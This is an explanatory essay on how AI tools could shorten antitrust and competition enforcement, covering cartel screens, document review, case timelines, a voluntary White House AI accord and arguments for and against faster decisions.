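Competition agencies have long used software to look for cartels whose members secretly agree on who will win public tenders. Brazil's CADE has searched procurement data for suspicious patterns for more than a decade. Spain's authority has a machine-learning tool for the same purpose, and the CMA began testing one in early 2025. In Switzerland, a statistical test of bids for road works led the authority to open an investigation in 2013, which ended with fines in 2016.

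In *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels*, Huber and Imhof (2019) trained software on Swiss tenders, and it correctly classified 84% of those it had not seen before. That is accurate enough to decide where to investigate, but far from enough to prove a violation. Such tools shorten the time regulators take to notice a possible violation, which most procedural reforms do not address. However, they need comparable data on many transactions and are less help with an unfamiliar practice by a single firm.

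Document review has the best-measured savings. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that lawyers using trained software could match or beat a full manual review while reading only about 2% of the documents. American agencies have accepted such software in merger investigations for more than a decade, yet the average significant investigation reached a record length in 2025. The volume of documents had also grown, and much of an investigation's time goes into waiting and negotiating.

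Newer AI systems can also summarise evidence, find contradictions and write drafts. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants estimated that an AI assistant saved them 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their working time. Better models should save considerably more, but competition agencies have published little about how much time AI saves over a whole case. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation wanted to use Google's Gemini to turn an idea for a rule into a draft ready for White House review within 30 days. The public comment period and any lawsuits would take additional time.

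| Stage | Work that AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Searching bids, prices and complaints | Getting data that firms do not publish |
| Investigating | Reading documents, checking replies for gaps, economic analysis | Waiting for firms to answer, interviewing witnesses |
| Deciding | Drafting objections and decisions | The firm's defence, hearings, deliberation |
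| Appealing | Legal research and drafting | Court calendars, hearings, deliberation |
| Carrying out the remedy | Monitoring compliance | Rivals and customers adapting |

In the Google search case, nearly three years passed between the complaint and the trial. If AI had cut pretrial preparation to one year, the remedies decision would have come about three years after the complaint instead of almost five. However, the Microsoft trial in 1998 opened five months after the complaint, so the judge's timetable can matter as much as AI.

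An authority can lose a whole case by restricting a firm's right to defend itself. In 2018 the Commission fined the chipmaker Qualcomm €997 million for paying Apple to use only its chips. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2022, partly because officials had not kept proper records of interviews and had not let Qualcomm respond to a change in their case. An AI system could have kept the records, but Qualcomm would still have needed time to respond.

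Firms can also use AI to produce longer replies, more objections and more expert reports. Automated filings caused trouble before modern chatbots. When the US telecoms regulator consulted on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software. Officials can easily group identical comments, but AI could make each one different and add an argument the agency has to answer.

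Courts limit this problem by capping the length of written arguments, and agencies could do the same. They could also give AI-run enterprises less time to reply. Companies told the Commission that its deadlines for information requests are too short because they have to hire lawyers, consultants and IT specialists. An enterprise with fully digital records and AI workers to search them could reasonably answer within days. Its records might be far larger than a human firm's, since it could log every decision, but the authority's AI could search them too.

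### The White House accord

A voluntary agreement avoids most of these procedures. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

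If the companies meet these dates, they will have auditors 93 days after the accord and standards 124 days after it. The federal rules in the GAO's sample took about four years on average. A drawback of the fast schedule is that the companies have to hire the auditors a month before the standards are due.

The accord is much weaker than a rule because a company that misses a deadline breaks a promise but faces no automatic penalty. The FTC might be able to sue a company for misleading the public about its safety practices, but a new case would bring its own delays. Like the evaluators already inside Anthropic and OpenAI, the auditors will depend heavily on the companies' cooperation.

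Companies have kept earlier promises of this kind unevenly. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on commitments made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average score was 52% overall and 17% for protecting models from theft. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they published.

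An accord can still be useful while an agency writes a rule, and the agency could use the accord's standards as a first draft. But like the laws on AI models, the accord would not bind an AI-run enterprise that rented its model.

### The case against speed

*The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), by the law professor Frank Easterbrook, argues that courts should worry more about wrongly condemning a business practice than about wrongly allowing one. If a court lets a monopolist off, its high prices attract competitors, who eventually bring prices down. But when a court condemns a useful practice, other firms have to avoid it too, and competition cannot restore it while the precedent stands. Because judges often cannot tell useful practices from harmful ones, Easterbrook wanted plaintiffs to pass several preliminary tests before a full inquiry, such as showing that the firm has market power.

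His argument is mainly about how much an authority should have to prove. It counts against presumptions and against deadlines that force officials to decide on little evidence, but not against an AI tool that reads the same documents faster.

ACT argues that slow review is itself harmful, especially to small firms. It says that acquisitions account for more than 90% of exits by venture-backed start-ups, so investors who doubt that a start-up can be sold may not fund it. The data company Verisk abandoned its purchase of AccuLynx, a small software company, in December 2025 because the FTC had not finished its review by the date the companies had agreed. ACT also cites a new notification form, since struck down by a court, that the FTC estimated took 105 hours to complete, up from 37.

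Some of ACT's examples are weaker. It lists the failure of a major clinical trial among Grail's troubles after Illumina had to sell it, but the merger review could not have caused that failure. Long reviews directly affect few deals because second requests are rare, though the fear of one may discourage other deals. ACT and supporters of stronger enforcement both want quicker decisions, but they disagree about what should happen when the evidence is still unclear at the deadline.

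The reply to Easterbrook is that markets may correct a monopoly too slowly. He accepted that the correction could take a long time and that society would lose in the meantime. Jonathan Baker, an American antitrust scholar, argued in 2015 that the entry of new competitors often fails to restrain dominant firms, and that courts do revise bad precedents. In a September 2026 speech excerpted by the European Commission, Ribera said that traditional enforcement had sometimes come late in digital markets, so the EU needed ex ante rules.

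An authority can use a simple calculation to decide whether to act now or wait. Let p be the probability that a practice is harmful, H the harm that acting now would prevent, and C the loss from restraining the firm if the practice is harmless. Acting now is better on average if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that p must exceed C ÷ (C + H). This threshold is 50% if H and C are equal, and 20% if H is four times C.

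Fast growth alone does not lower this threshold. A firm that quadruples in a year can do four times as much harm, but a mistaken order also deprives four times as many customers of something useful. Lasting dominance does lower it, because the harm then continues for years after the ruling. A mistaken order can also have lasting effects if the firm permanently loses its lead or has to give away its technology.

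An authority needs less evidence to justify an order that is easy to lift, because a mistake then does less harm. An authority that was 30% sure that an AI-run marketplace was unlawfully shutting out competitors might reasonably order it to keep its interface open. It would need much better evidence to break the marketplace up.
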